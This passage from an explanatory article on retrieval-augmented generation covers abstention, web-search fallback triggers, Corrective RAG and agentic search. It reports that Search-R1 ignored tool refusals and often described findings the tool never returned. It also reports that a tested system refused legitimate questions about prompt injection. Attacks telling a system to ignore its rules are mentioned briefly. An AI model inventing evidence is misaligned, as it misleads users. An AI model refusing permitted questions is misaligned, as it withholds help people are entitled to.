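| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Models declined to answer at least half the time, but three of the four were wrong in more than a third of cases. Better retrieval would not have removed every error, since even with sufficient context Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong 14.3% of the time and GPT-4o 12.7%.

The models answered correctly without sufficient text much more often on the larger benchmarks. When the text was insufficient, GPT-4o answered 61.4% of questions correctly on Musique and 44.1% on FreshQA. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a model could guess correctly, and sometimes a passage supplied one of the facts needed and the model remembered the other. Joren and colleagues think most of these correct answers came from what the models learned in training.

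They also found that retrieved passages made models less willing to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Much of that drop is welcome, because many of the passages contained the answer. Gemma's results are more worrying. Rashtchian and Juan report that it was wrong on 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The second figure covers only questions whose passages were inadequate. Those questions may be harder than average, so the passages may not have caused the whole increase.

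A newer study found the opposite. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models on the 300 questions about Minecraft additions that were missing from their copy of the wiki. On average, the models acknowledged that they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% of the time with five retrieved passages. The results probably conflict because the models behaved differently without retrieval. The models in this test seldom admitted ignorance. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made up a number for copper horse armor without passages but declined to answer with them. A page that lists the other kinds of horse armor may make it easier to notice that copper is missing. Google's models were already cautious without retrieval, and passages gave them something to guess from.

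Thakur and colleagues then let the models request up to two more rounds of searching when they judged the passages inadequate. The rate of correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. For example, GPT-OSS 120B first declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The experiment can't separate the effect of new queries from that of having more text, but it shows a risk of repeated searching, since each round brings more material that looks almost relevant.

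Searching again helps when the knowledge base contains the answer. Google's current Agentic RAG product has a component that compares the retrieved passages with the request, identifies what is missing and starts another search. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) reports that the system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly while choosing among four document collections. One of the four was the benchmark's own set of documents, so continued searching could find the answers, and the result provides little evidence of how the system handles questions whose answers are missing.

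### Choosing when to answer

The simplest use of a sufficiency rater is to decline whenever it labels the context insufficient. That would throw away all the correct answers that models give without sufficient text. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model, a logistic regression, to predict whether an answer would be wrong. It takes two inputs:

1. the language model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct
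2. a yes-or-no sufficiency label from a smaller, cheaper rater

The system declines when the predicted risk passes a threshold that the developer sets. Moving the threshold trades coverage, the share of questions answered, against accuracy on the questions attempted. At the same coverage, adding the sufficiency label to the confidence estimate raised that accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The largest gains were for Gemma on HotpotQA. The label did not improve accuracy for Gemma on Musique, where the model got only 18.4% of questions right.

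Training the model itself to decline was less successful. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on questions from Musique. For a fifth of the questions, chosen from those with insufficient context, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". The model declined 11.8% of test questions before the training and 2.2% after it.

Developers can also tell the model to answer only from the text, but the results vary widely. Chen and colleagues instructed 12 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with too little evidence, and some refused more than a quarter of the questions with sufficient evidence.

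In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) nearly eliminated unsupported claims about missing information by adding one sentence to the prompt. He asked three-part questions about subjects such as visas and university admission, and supplied reference material that often covered only some of the parts. By default, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts. When the prompt told it to answer only from the material and to say when a part was missing, the rate fell to 0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 90% to 6%. The remaining errors were exaggerations, such as turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into "no". This was a pilot with 30 cases written by one person, and the texts were short and clean. Real search results contain more that can mislead a model, and the same kind of instruction helped Haiku far less with them.

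### Deleting the answer from the index

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (*Search Engines Never Say No*, October 2026) tested agents with a search tool on 257 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 300 from HotpotQA. The agents searched an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages by keyword, up to eight times per question. The researchers ran each question twice, once with the full index and once after removing the articles that hold the answer (about 30 passages per question) and any other passage that contained the answer's wording.

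The strict filtering matters because removing the labeled source often leaves the answer in other documents. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, found that 28% to 72% of retrieved contexts without a labeled source document still contained the answer, and that the share rose as retrieval improved. To avoid this, Chandradevan and colleagues kept a question only if none of the top 50 remaining passages contained its answer. Only 257 of 2,837 Natural Questions candidates passed all the filters. A scan of the passages shown to agents after the deletions found no answers, so any correct reply had to come from memory.

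Every agent except Search-R1, which kept its native prompt, had a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that allowed it to reply "unknown". The researchers compared the ordinary search tool with two changes. One added a sentence to the system prompt requiring "unknown" when the results held no supporting evidence. The other changed the tool to reply "No reliable results were found for this query" and add that the index might lack the information. The table gives the share of deleted-article questions each agent declined, with Natural Questions first and HotpotQA second.

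| Agent | Ordinary tool | Extra instruction | Tool refuses and explains | Tool also suggests "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15% / 12% | 20% / 18% | 91% / 97% | 95% / 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21% / 41% | 34% / 51% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% / 41% | 25% / 47% | 34% / 80% | 70% / 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1% / 2% | 11% / 17% | 2% / 4% | 6% / 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% / 2% | 21% / 20% | 3% / 5% | 5% / 7% |
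| Search-R1 | 0% / 0% | not run | 1% / 1% | 5% / 4% |

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, open models from Alibaba, followed the tool's refusal almost every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less consistently. Averaged over the three models and both question sets, the refusal with an explanation raised abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. The extra instruction raised abstention only to 32.3%. Since the tool refused only when the articles were missing, accuracy on the full index didn't change.

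The wording of the refusal had a large effect on abstention. For the same three agents, a bare code meaning "no result" led to 79.5% abstention, as did an empty list. A message suggesting another query or the answer "unknown" raised this to 92.5%. A warning placed above the usual irrelevant passages achieved 29.2%, barely better than no warning. Agents seem to use the passages they see regardless of any warning above them.

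Search-R1 is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, with a reward for answers that exactly match the reference. After a refusal, it searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong runs after refusals, its reasoning described a finding that the tool had never returned. Its training is a likely reason. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), most leading search agents learn from a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Under that reward, as under plain accuracy, a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

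### Answering from memory

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the strongest models in the experiment, mostly answered despite the refusals. Together they correctly answered 39% of the deleted-article questions when the tool refused and 37% with the ordinary tool. On Natural Questions with refusals, for example, Opus 5.5 was right on 46.3% of questions, wrong on 46.3%, and declined 2.7%. The scoring looked for the reference answer's wording and missed some correct replies, so the true error rates are somewhat lower.

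Both models responded better to the system prompt than to the tool, but the result wasn't clearly an improvement. On Natural Questions, the instruction raised Opus 5.5's abstention rate from 0.4% to 21.4%, but most of the new refusals replaced answers that would have been right. Its correct answers fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while its wrong ones fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. Under the Comprehensive RAG Benchmark's scoring, truthfulness would drop from −0.11 to −0.28. Sonnet 5.5 did better, losing 3.9 points of correct answers and avoiding 5.0 points of wrong ones.

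Whether an answer from memory counts as a failure depends on what the system is for. The evaluation by do Rosario and colleagues penalized such answers even when they were correct. On the 18 questions that their documents couldn't answer, OpenAI's product was right in 6 of its 12 replies, CustomGPT.ai's in 6 of 9 and Google's in 33 of 53. A user of a document assistant can't tell from a fluent reply alone whether it is correct.

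These experiments probably overstate how useful a model's memory is when a company's knowledge base lacks the answer. They use public facts, many from Wikipedia, that models were trained on. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models on 3,869 benchmark questions without retrieval. A DeepSeek model got 36.65% exactly right and Qwen3-32B got 18.58%, so larger models have memorized more of these facts. Models are much less likely to have memorized the warranty on an obscure garden pump, and an agent that usually answers from memory would then guess.

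### Detecting the miss automatically

In the main experiment the tool refused exactly when the articles were missing, because the researchers knew which ones they had deleted. A deployed system needs a trigger, and triggers make mistakes. Chandradevan and colleagues measured two rates for each:

- **Recall:** the share of deleted-article questions on which the tool refused at least one search.
- **False refusals:** the share of questions with the full index on which the tool refused at least one search.

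They then plotted abstention against recall. For Qwen3-8B the relationship is close to a straight line. If an agent declines a share a₀ of the questions without refusals and a₁ when the tool always refuses, then a trigger with recall r should produce abstention of about

a₀ + r(a₁ − a₀)

On Natural Questions, a₀ is 15% and a₁ is 91%, so a trigger with 46% recall should give about 50%; the measured value was 45%. A developer could use the curve to estimate the benefit of a new trigger before installing it.

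The researchers tried four realistic triggers. One estimates whether the search succeeded from the keyword-search scores alone. Two use a reranker, a model that scores each passage against the query, with thresholds meant to allow 5% or 10% false refusals. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B strictly judges each passage, discards those that couldn't support an answer and refuses if none remain. The results below use Qwen3-8B as the agent and again list Natural Questions first.

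| Trigger | Recall | False refusals | Abstention when articles are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 15% / 12% |
| Search scores | 16% / 37% | 5% / 7% | 26% / 26% |
| Reranker, 5% target | 26% / 39% | 4% / 6% | 29% / 32% |
| Reranker, 10% target | 46% / 61% | 8% / 11% | 45% / 45% |
| Language-model judge | 61% / 71% | 28% / 34% | 54% / 57% |
| Perfect knowledge | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 91% / 97% |

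Every realistic trigger falls well short, and the one with the best recall refuses about three in ten answerable questions. Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that the detector is the weak point for agents that heed refusals. That fits Qwen3-8B, which usually searches only once or twice, better than it fits Claude Haiku 4.5. On HotpotQA, the reranker with the 10% target refused at least one search on 85% of Haiku's deleted-article questions, yet abstention rose only from 41% to 45%. Haiku searches about six times per question there, and the searches that weren't refused probably gave it passages to answer from.

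### From refusing to searching the web

This experiment tested refusal and never sent an agent to the web, so any conclusions about web fallback are inferences. The deleted-article questions are all knowledge gaps, so a fallback should start when the answer is "unknown".

Designs like deepset's search the web only after the model responds that its passages lack the answer. The closest match in the experiment is the extra instruction. With it, the Qwen3 models and Haiku declined 18% to 51% of the time, and Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined 11% to 21% of the time. If those rates carry over, such a fallback would miss about half or more of the gaps, and would miss them most often with the stronger models. Code that starts the web search directly doesn't depend on the model declining.

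False alarms should also do less harm when they trigger a web search than when they trigger a refusal. If a tool wrongly refuses, an agent that follows it withholds an answer it could have given. If a fallback fires wrongly, the user waits for an unnecessary search, but the model may still have the original passages. Suppose a help assistant receives 100 questions, 20 of which its manual can't answer. At the Natural Questions rates, the reranker with the 10% target would send about 9 of those 20 to the web, along with 7 of the other 80. The language-model judge would send 12 of the 20 and 23 of the 80. The judge would be hard to accept as a refusal rule, but it might be reasonable as a fallback trigger, provided the extra web pages don't displace good answers from the manual.

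## How much does an automatic switch to web search gain?

An automatic switch to web search raises accuracy when the knowledge base has many gaps, but it can lower accuracy when there are few. The best-known method, Corrective RAG, gained 4.4 percentage points on a 2024 test, and much of that came from removing irrelevant text from the retrieved passages, which needs no web search. Any such method depends on its trigger, which has to detect when the knowledge base has failed without firing on questions the knowledge base can answer.

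### Four kinds of trigger

The common triggers all run after the first search, because a question's wording is weak evidence of whether the knowledge base holds the answer. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) trained several kinds of model to decide, from the question alone, whether plain search of the Danish National Encyclopedia (about 240,000 articles) would be enough or a language model should first rework the query. The best classifier chose to have the query reworked for over 90% of 5,000 real questions, although plain search had found sources for 72.2% of a separate sample of 1,000 real questions.

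A **similarity threshold** adds almost no computation, because the search already scores each passage and the program only has to switch to the web when the best score is below a set value, such as 0.6. Many systems work this way, though the best score is a weak signal of whether the search succeeded. In *The Magnitude Mirage*, Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) tested 11 search models on 28 datasets and measured the chance that a successful search gets a higher top score than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This chance ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 on questions that only require matching the meaning, and from 0.52 to 0.61 on questions that require logical reasoning.

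The gap between the best score and the 25th-best worked better for almost every search model. When a search finds the right passage, that passage tends to score well above the others, whereas a failed search returns many passages with similar scores. The manual search for the Ardle 3's warranty would probably look like a failed one, with several passages about the right pump and none scoring much higher than the rest. Holdcroft and colleagues also had a language model answer the reasoning questions from the retrieved text. It correctly answered 63.5% of all questions, 65.8% of the tenth with the highest top scores, and 74.1% of the tenth with the largest gaps. The gap is still a rough guide, since it reached only about 0.65 on reasoning questions.

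A **trained passage grader** is a separate model that reads the question beside each passage and scores its relevance. Corrective RAG uses one. Besides approving relevant passages that lack the answer, a grader that reads passages one at a time can miss an answer spread across several of them, as Chen and colleagues point out. Their own scorer, RINSE, judges the whole set. It adds up three signals:

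- how fully the passages deal with each part of the question
- whether at least one of them contains something that could be the answer
- a small language model's estimate of whether the set as a whole is enough

Across six datasets, RINSE ranked a sufficient set of passages above an insufficient one 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the frontier model mentioned in the previous section. On its weakest dataset, RINSE did so 68.4% of the time. It takes 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor.

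With a **fixed "no answer" word**, as in deepset's tutorial described earlier, the model that writes the answer also decides whether to search the web. If it declines in other words, such as "The documents don't mention this", the customer gets that sentence and no search runs. deepset wrote its prompt for GPT-4o mini and notes that other models may need a different one.

Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the passages were insufficient. Phi-4 declined 60% of questions with insufficient passages and 18% of those with sufficient passages. The rates were 51% and 12% for Qwen3-32B, and 17% and 3% for Zephyr-7B. Among these 12 models, those that declined more questions with insufficient passages usually also declined more with sufficient ones.

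A **statistical test** checks whether a new question resembles the ones that the collection can answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?*, describe the steps:

1. Collect questions that the knowledge base can answer, or have a language model write some from its passages.
2. Give each question a distance from the collection, for example the similarity to its closest passage with the sign reversed.
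3. Calculate the distance of the new question in the same way.
4. Estimate the p-value, which is roughly the share of known questions that lie farther away than the new one.
5. Treat the new question as outside the collection if the p-value is 5% or less.

The estimate for n known questions is p = 1 − (1 + c)/(1 + n), where c is the number of them no farther away than the new question. If 195 of 199 known questions are at least as close, p = 1 − 196/200 = 0.02, which is below the 5% limit, so the system would search the web. The limit is also the expected rate of false alarms, but this is not guaranteed if a language model wrote the known questions.

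Li and colleagues found that the test is excellent at detecting a change of subject but much weaker when the subjects are similar. With a knowledge base of medical textbooks, it scored 0.9999 at separating medical exam questions from common-sense questions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. With a knowledge base of biomedical abstracts, it scored 0.58 to 0.66 at separating two sets of biomedical research questions. An assistant for the Ardle 3 could therefore use the test to catch a question about baking, but a question about the pump's warranty is too close to the manual's contents for the test to catch reliably.

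### When switching pays

A short formula shows when a fallback raises accuracy. It uses these quantities:

- h is the share of questions with a knowledge gap.
- r is the trigger's recall, the share of gap questions that it sends to the web.
- f is the false-trigger rate, the share of the other questions that it sends to the web.
- w and m are the accuracy on gap questions with and without the web.
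- k and b are the accuracy on the other questions when the system answers from the knowledge base and from the web.

(Here k is an accuracy. In the scoring rule described earlier, the same letter was the penalty for a wrong answer.)

Without a fallback, the system's accuracy is

h·m + (1 − h)·k

With a fallback, a share r of the gap questions moves from accuracy m to accuracy w, and a share f of the others moves from k to b:

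h·[r·w + (1 − r)·m] + (1 − h)·[(1 − f)·k + f·b]

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves the gain:

**gain = h·r·(w − m) − (1 − h)·f·(k − b)**

The value of m is often above zero because models answer some gap questions from memory.

The table applies the formula, with invented numbers, to two assistants that use the same trigger. One is the pump assistant, whose manual leaves out a lot that the manufacturer's website covers. The other answers employees' questions from a nearly complete staff handbook. When it searches the web, it mostly finds other employers' rules.

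| | Pump assistant | Staff handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a gap (h) | 30% | 5% |
| Recall of the trigger (r) | 60% | 60% |
| False-trigger rate (f) | 10% | 10% |
| Gap questions, web (w) | 70% | 40% |
| Gap questions, no web (m) | 10% | 10% |
| Other questions, knowledge base (k) | 85% | 90% |
| Other questions, web (b) | 65% | 50% |
| Accuracy without fallback | 62.5% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy with fallback | 71.9% | 83.1% |
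| **Gain in points** | **+9.4** | **−2.9** |

Out of 1,000 questions, the pump assistant sends 180 of its 300 gap questions to the web and gets 126 of them right instead of 18. It also sends 70 questions that the manual could have answered, and loses 14 correct answers as a result. The handbook assistant gains only 9 correct answers on its gap questions and loses 38 on the 95 questions it sends by mistake. The fallback would break even there if the false-trigger rate were about 2.4%.

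Better recall can therefore make results worse. In the previous section's deleted-article experiment, a reranker caught 46% of the missing answers with 8% false alarms, and a language-model judge caught 61% with 28% false alarms. Both would gain about 7 points with the pump assistant's other numbers, but with the handbook's, the reranker would lose about 2 points and the judge almost 10.

The formula is exact only if w, m, k and b are averages over the questions that the trigger sends to the web, and those questions may not be typical. False alarms probably happen on harder questions, where the knowledge base does worse than average, so the real loss may be smaller than the calculated loss.

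When the trigger is a "no answer" word, the system searches the web only after the model has declined to answer. On those questions the accuracy without the web is zero, so m and k are both zero and the gain is h·r·w + (1 − h)·f·b, which can't be negative. Adding this kind of fallback therefore can't lower plain accuracy, even though some of the web answers replace refusals with wrong answers. The formula also works for scores that penalize errors. If the web answers are 50% right and 40% wrong, for example, each search changes the score by an average of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 points when a wrong answer loses 1 point, and by 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1 points when it loses 4. Unanswerable questions would lower the score further, since no web page can supply their answers.

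Few studies measure these quantities on real traffic. Hussain and Nielbo provide two useful estimates, although their second step searched the same encyclopedia again instead of the web. Their estimate of h depended heavily on who wrote the questions. Over 90% of questions written by a language model appeared to need the second step, compared with only 27.8% of real users' questions. Real users mostly typed short phrases that matched an article's wording. A company that tests its fallback on machine-written questions may therefore greatly overestimate how often the fallback will be useful.

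Hussain and Nielbo also estimated the harm from unnecessary searching, k − b in the formula. They took 722 real questions for which plain search had already found sources and compared the answers with those from a method that needs more computation, in which a language model first writes a hypothetical answer and the system searches for passages like it. On a five-point scale, the second method was worse on 21.2% of the questions, by an average of 2.0 points, and better on 19.3%, by an average of 1.3. The rest were ties.

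Running the extra steps only when a search returned no documents scored 4.08 overall, compared with 3.94 for using the slower method every time, and cut the average response time from 96 to 66 seconds. In a simulation, also running them when the search found only one or two documents lowered quality slightly. The scoring gives the lowest mark whenever the system finds no source, so it favors any step that finds one.

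A fallback can gain much more if its source is good. In *DynaRAG*, Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a system on the Comprehensive RAG Benchmark. A language model scores up to five saved web pages per question, and if the best score is below a threshold, the system calls an outside data service. With Llama 3 70B, adding the service raised accuracy from 29.1% to 41.0% and reduced wrong answers from 25.3% to 22.1%. Truthfulness, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, rose from 0.04 to 0.19. A simpler system that pasted the web pages straight into the prompt got 34.2% right and 43.1% wrong.

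The services in this test were the benchmark's simulated databases, which covered 2.6 million entities, so they were probably more reliable than a live web search. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the system never calls the service if an outdated page gets a high score.

### How Corrective RAG works

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, combined a trained grader with web search and a filter for irrelevant text. The grader is a version of T5-large, a language model with 0.77 billion parameters, which makes it about a ninth the size of the 7-billion-parameter models that wrote the answers. The method has five steps:

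1. **Grading.** The system retrieves about ten passages for a question. The grader reads the question with each passage separately and gives it a score from −1 to 1.
2. **Choosing an action.** If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, the action is "Correct" and the system uses the knowledge base. If every passage scores below a lower threshold, the action is "Incorrect", and the system discards the passages and searches the web. In all other cases the action is "Ambiguous" and the system uses both.
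3. **Filtering.** The system cuts the passages it keeps into strips of a few sentences. The same grader scores each strip, and the system drops those below −0.5 and joins up to five of the best in their original order.
4. **Searching the web.** For "Incorrect" and "Ambiguous", ChatGPT turns the question into at most three keywords. "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" becomes "Henry Feilden, occupation". The system takes up to five links from Google, preferring Wikipedia, and uses the grader to select paragraphs from the pages.
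5. **Answering.** The language model writes its answer from the text that remains.

The thresholds depend on the dataset. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, they were 0.59 and −0.99. The lower threshold is almost the minimum possible score, so the system abandons the knowledge base only when the grader scores every passage as almost certainly useless. On a biography-writing task, the upper threshold was 0.95. A developer with a different knowledge base would have to find new values.

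Yan and colleagues added the "Ambiguous" action because a version with only two actions was too sensitive to the grader's mistakes. With this action, the model still has the passages from the manual when the system searches the web unnecessarily, so b in the formula stays closer to k.

Yan and colleagues trained the grader on examples from PopQA, which gives the title of the Wikipedia article on each question's subject. They used these titles to find relevant passages, and took other passages from the search results as irrelevant examples. The grader therefore learned to recognize passages from the right article, which don't necessarily contain the answer. On held-out PopQA questions, it judged the retrieval results correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% to 64.7% for ChatGPT, depending on the prompt. The 84.3% figure doesn't show how often the grader accepted bad results or rejected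 good ones.

### What produced the improvement?

Yan and colleagues tested two models on 1,399 PopQA questions about obscure subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. One was LLaMA-2-7B, and the other was a version of it fine-tuned for Self-RAG, an earlier method in which the model judges the passages it retrieves. The table gives the share of correct answers for the full method and several partial versions.

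| System | LLaMA-2-7B | Self-RAG version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| RAG with web text always added | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| Filtered knowledge-base text only | 52.4% | 56.7% |
| Filtered web text only | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| Filtered text from both, always | 52.7% | 58.0% |
| Full Corrective RAG | **54.9%** | **59.8%** |
| Full method, knowledge-base passages unfiltered | 49.8% | 54.2% |

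Filtering passages seems to matter more than switching to web search. With LLaMA-2-7B, filtering the knowledge-base passages gained 1.9 points without any web search, while adding web text to every question gained 1.7. Without the filter, the method scored below plain RAG, even though it still had its grader, three actions and web search.

Switching, or choosing an action for each question, added 2.2 points over always using filtered text from both sources. In the Self-RAG version, switching added 1.8 points and filtering added 3.9. The individual actions mattered less. When the researchers removed "Incorrect" and treated those questions as "Ambiguous", LLaMA-2-7B lost only 0.5 points, or about seven questions, so discarding the knowledge-base passages was hardly better than keeping them and adding web text.

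The choice of web text had a larger effect. Sending the original question to the search engine instead of keywords lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and using the full text of web pages instead of selected paragraphs lowered it by 4.0. Filtered web text alone did worse than filtered knowledge-base text for both models. If that also holds for the questions that a trigger sends to the web by mistake, k is higher than b and false triggers lower accuracy.

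The gain of 4.4 points over plain RAG amounts to about 62 more correct answers. It may not carry over to a company's knowledge base for several reasons:

- PopQA ties each question to a Wikipedia article, and the web search preferred Wikipedia. The fallback may often have found passages that the first search missed, and not facts that were missing from the collection.
- The grader learned from other PopQA questions, so it had practice on exactly this kind of question.
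- Both models had 7 billion parameters and are several generations old. Newer models may be less easily distracted by irrelevant text, which would reduce the benefit of filtering, and they also remember more facts.
- The researchers measured accuracy and didn't check whether the text shown to the model supported its answers. An answer from memory counted the same as one from a web page.

The test that most closely simulated a knowledge gap randomly removed some of the accurate passages. Accuracy then fell more slowly with the corrective steps than without them.

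Corrective RAG also raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy over plain RAG, from 48.9% to 59.5% on true-or-false health claims and from 43.4% to 53.7% on multiple-choice science questions. These gains are hard to interpret because the model often failed to reply in the required format. On the health claims, plain RAG scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### A 2026 reproduction

In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt Corrective RAG with free components, keeping the original grader and using Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, to generate answers. On 1,385 PopQA questions, the rebuilt system scored 54.4%, compared with 51.4% for plain RAG with one passage and 54.9% for the original system.

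However, the 54.4% involved no web search. When the grader chose "Incorrect", the model answered from memory, and when it chose "Ambiguous", the model had no outside text to add. The 3.0-point gain therefore came from grading and filtering, which agrees with the original ablations. Accuracy varied greatly with the grader's decision:

| Action | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54.4% | 78.1% |
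| Ambiguous | 27.4% | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 18.2% | 36.1% |

Yalavarthi describes the difference between the 78.1% and plain RAG's 51.4% as an improvement, but the two figures cover different questions. The 78.1% covers only questions whose passages the grader judged good, and plain RAG would presumably have done well on those too. The table does show that the grader's decision predicts success, a property that a trigger for web search needs.

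Surprisingly, the model did better on "Incorrect" questions, for which it had no passages, than on "Ambiguous" ones. The types of question probably explain much of this. Of the "Incorrect" questions, the model correctly answered 73% of those about countries and 55% of those about sports. Questions of these two types have a limited set of likely answers, and a name often hints at the country. The model got none of the questions about authors, composers and film directors right.

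Yalavarthi then added a Wikipedia search for the "Ambiguous" questions. The search found a page for 82.3% of them, but accuracy on them rose only from 19.3% to 23.0%, and overall accuracy fell from 54.4% to 53.2%. The improvement on "Ambiguous" questions should have raised overall accuracy by about one point, so accuracy on the remaining questions must have dropped by about three points, although the search didn't involve them. Each figure comes from a single run, and the overall drop is only about 17 questions. The reproduction therefore provides no evidence that the fallback search helped, but it's too small and inconsistent to show that the search did harm.

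Yalavarthi estimated how much each word contributed to the grader's score. When the grader scored the article on Henry Feilden against a question about his occupation, the name "Henry" raised the score more than the word "occupation" did. When it scored a passage on cell biology against the same question, "Henry" lowered the score sharply. A passage that correctly answered who directed *Titanic* got a low score, perhaps because the training questions included few film titles. Yalavarthi concludes that the grader mostly matches names, but the analysis covered only nine examples.

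For questions about a person's religion, the grader most often rated the retrieved passages "Correct", yet the system answered only 5.0% of the questions correctly. The passages were probably about the right person but didn't mention religion. There were only 40 such questions, but they closely resemble the warranty problem. Every passage in the Ardle 3's manual is about the Ardle 3, so a grader that matches names would approve the passage on winter storage, and the system would not search the web for the warranty.

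The grader also failed on science questions, which seldom name a person. It labeled 88.3% of them "Ambiguous", so it barely distinguished good passages from bad ones. If its labels triggered a web-search fallback, the system would search the web for nearly all of these questions. The rebuilt system answered 85.2% of them correctly, compared with 84.8% for plain RAG, and Yalavarthi attributes the high scores to what Phi-3-mini had learned in training.

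### A fallback that left abstention unchanged

Krishnan (2025), in *Beyond Component Strength*, added a web fallback to a RAG system with a 57-document knowledge base and found no benefit from the fallback alone. If the best passage scored below 0.6 for similarity, the system searched the web and merged the results with the local passages. One model then wrote an answer, and a second checked its claims against the sources.

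Krishnan tested the fallback on 25 questions: fifteen ordinary factual ones and ten legitimate ones about AI security that resemble attacks, such as "What is a prompt injection attack and how does it work?" Without the fallback, the system declined all ten security questions, an abstention rate of 40%. With it, the system searched the web for 40% of the questions, but the abstention rate was still 40%, and the average response time rose from 5.2 to 6.0 seconds.

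Krishnan argues that extra documents are useless unless the checking step can make use of them. The results fit that explanation, but the fallback may also have had little to add. The knowledge base had no relevant documents for seven of the fifteen factual questions, yet the system answered them all, presumably from memory. If the searches went to these questions, accuracy was already high without the web. If they went to the security questions, the web should have supplied good answers, since explanations of prompt injection are easy to find, and something after the search must have blocked them. Ten searches are too few to show how a fallback performs in general.

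The paper's main claim is that the fallback worked when combined with two other changes, a second checking model and thresholds that vary with question difficulty. Krishnan reports that the three changes together cut abstention from 40% to 2%, a 95% reduction. That comparison has two serious problems.

The two percentages come from different sets of questions. The 40% is ten of the 25 questions above, while the 2% is one of 50 questions. The additional 25 were attacks on the system, such as instructions to ignore its rules. The system should refuse those, so including them makes a low abstention rate harder to interpret.

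The labels also changed. When Krishnan added only the second checker, the system gave the same "I don't have enough information" reply to the ten security questions, but the software recorded them as "unsupported" instead of "abstained". As a result, abstention appeared to fall from 40% to 0%, and made-up answers appeared to rise from 0% to 40%. Krishnan identifies this as a labeling error, but the combined system includes the same checker and also has a 40% rate of made-up answers. The combined system could not have refused 34% of the attacks, as Krishnan reports, while abstaining on only one question in 50, unless many refusals were given another label.

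Much of the reported 95% reduction could therefore come from classifying refusals differently. To check this, an evaluator would need to run the original and combined systems on the same 50 questions, label refusals the same way for both, and count the correct answers, which the comparison omits.

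## Does it help to let the model choose its own sources?

Letting a model choose when and where to search helps most with questions that need several searches or close reading of long documents. For simpler questions, a fixed pipeline with a few well-chosen extra steps can find passages at least as well with about a third of the input tokens. Most of this evidence comes from agents that could search only a fixed collection. In the most detailed test of an agent with both a knowledge base and the web, removing the web lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 5.5 percentage points, and removing the knowledge base lowered it by at least three times as much.

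### How an agent decides

A fixed trigger determines once, after the first search, whether the system goes to the web. An agent chooses its next step after every tool result, and can reword the query, open a document, switch to another source or write its answer. It bases each choice on the question, the results so far, the developer's instructions and the description of each tool. Before the first search, its only information about what the knowledge base contains comes from those instructions and descriptions.

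A developer can write a web fallback into the instructions. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *HierSearch*, gave one of their agents three local search tools and two web tools. They told it to use the local ones first and the web ones "if the local search results are not sufficient". The model judges what is sufficient, so the developer has no threshold to adjust.

An agent can also choose a source based on the wording of the question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of a financial analyst's assistant that sends a question about the company's leave policy to internal documents and a question about yesterday's central bank announcement to the web. If web search were triggered only after retrieval, the assistant would first search the internal documents for the announcement.

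An agent that writes its own queries can use the results of one search to write the next. One of Tan and colleagues' test questions asks for the sibling of the writer of *Kapalkundala*, a Bengali novel. The agent's first search found that Bankim Chandra Chattopadhyay wrote it, and its second, for his siblings, found the correct answer, Sanjib Chandra Chattopadhyay. A pipeline that searches only once, using the original question, depends on that search to find both facts.

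The model also decides when to stop, unless it reaches a limit on the number of rounds first. Tang and colleagues point out that any rule for ending a loop can end it too early, which can't happen with a fixed sequence of steps.

When a threshold triggers the fallback, a developer can move it to trade recall (r) against the false-trigger rate (f), the two rates in the earlier formula for the gain from a fallback. With an agent, both rates depend on the model's judgment, and the developer can change them only through instructions, training or a different model. The developer can still measure them from the logs if someone has marked which questions the knowledge base can answer.

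### An agent against a fixed pipeline

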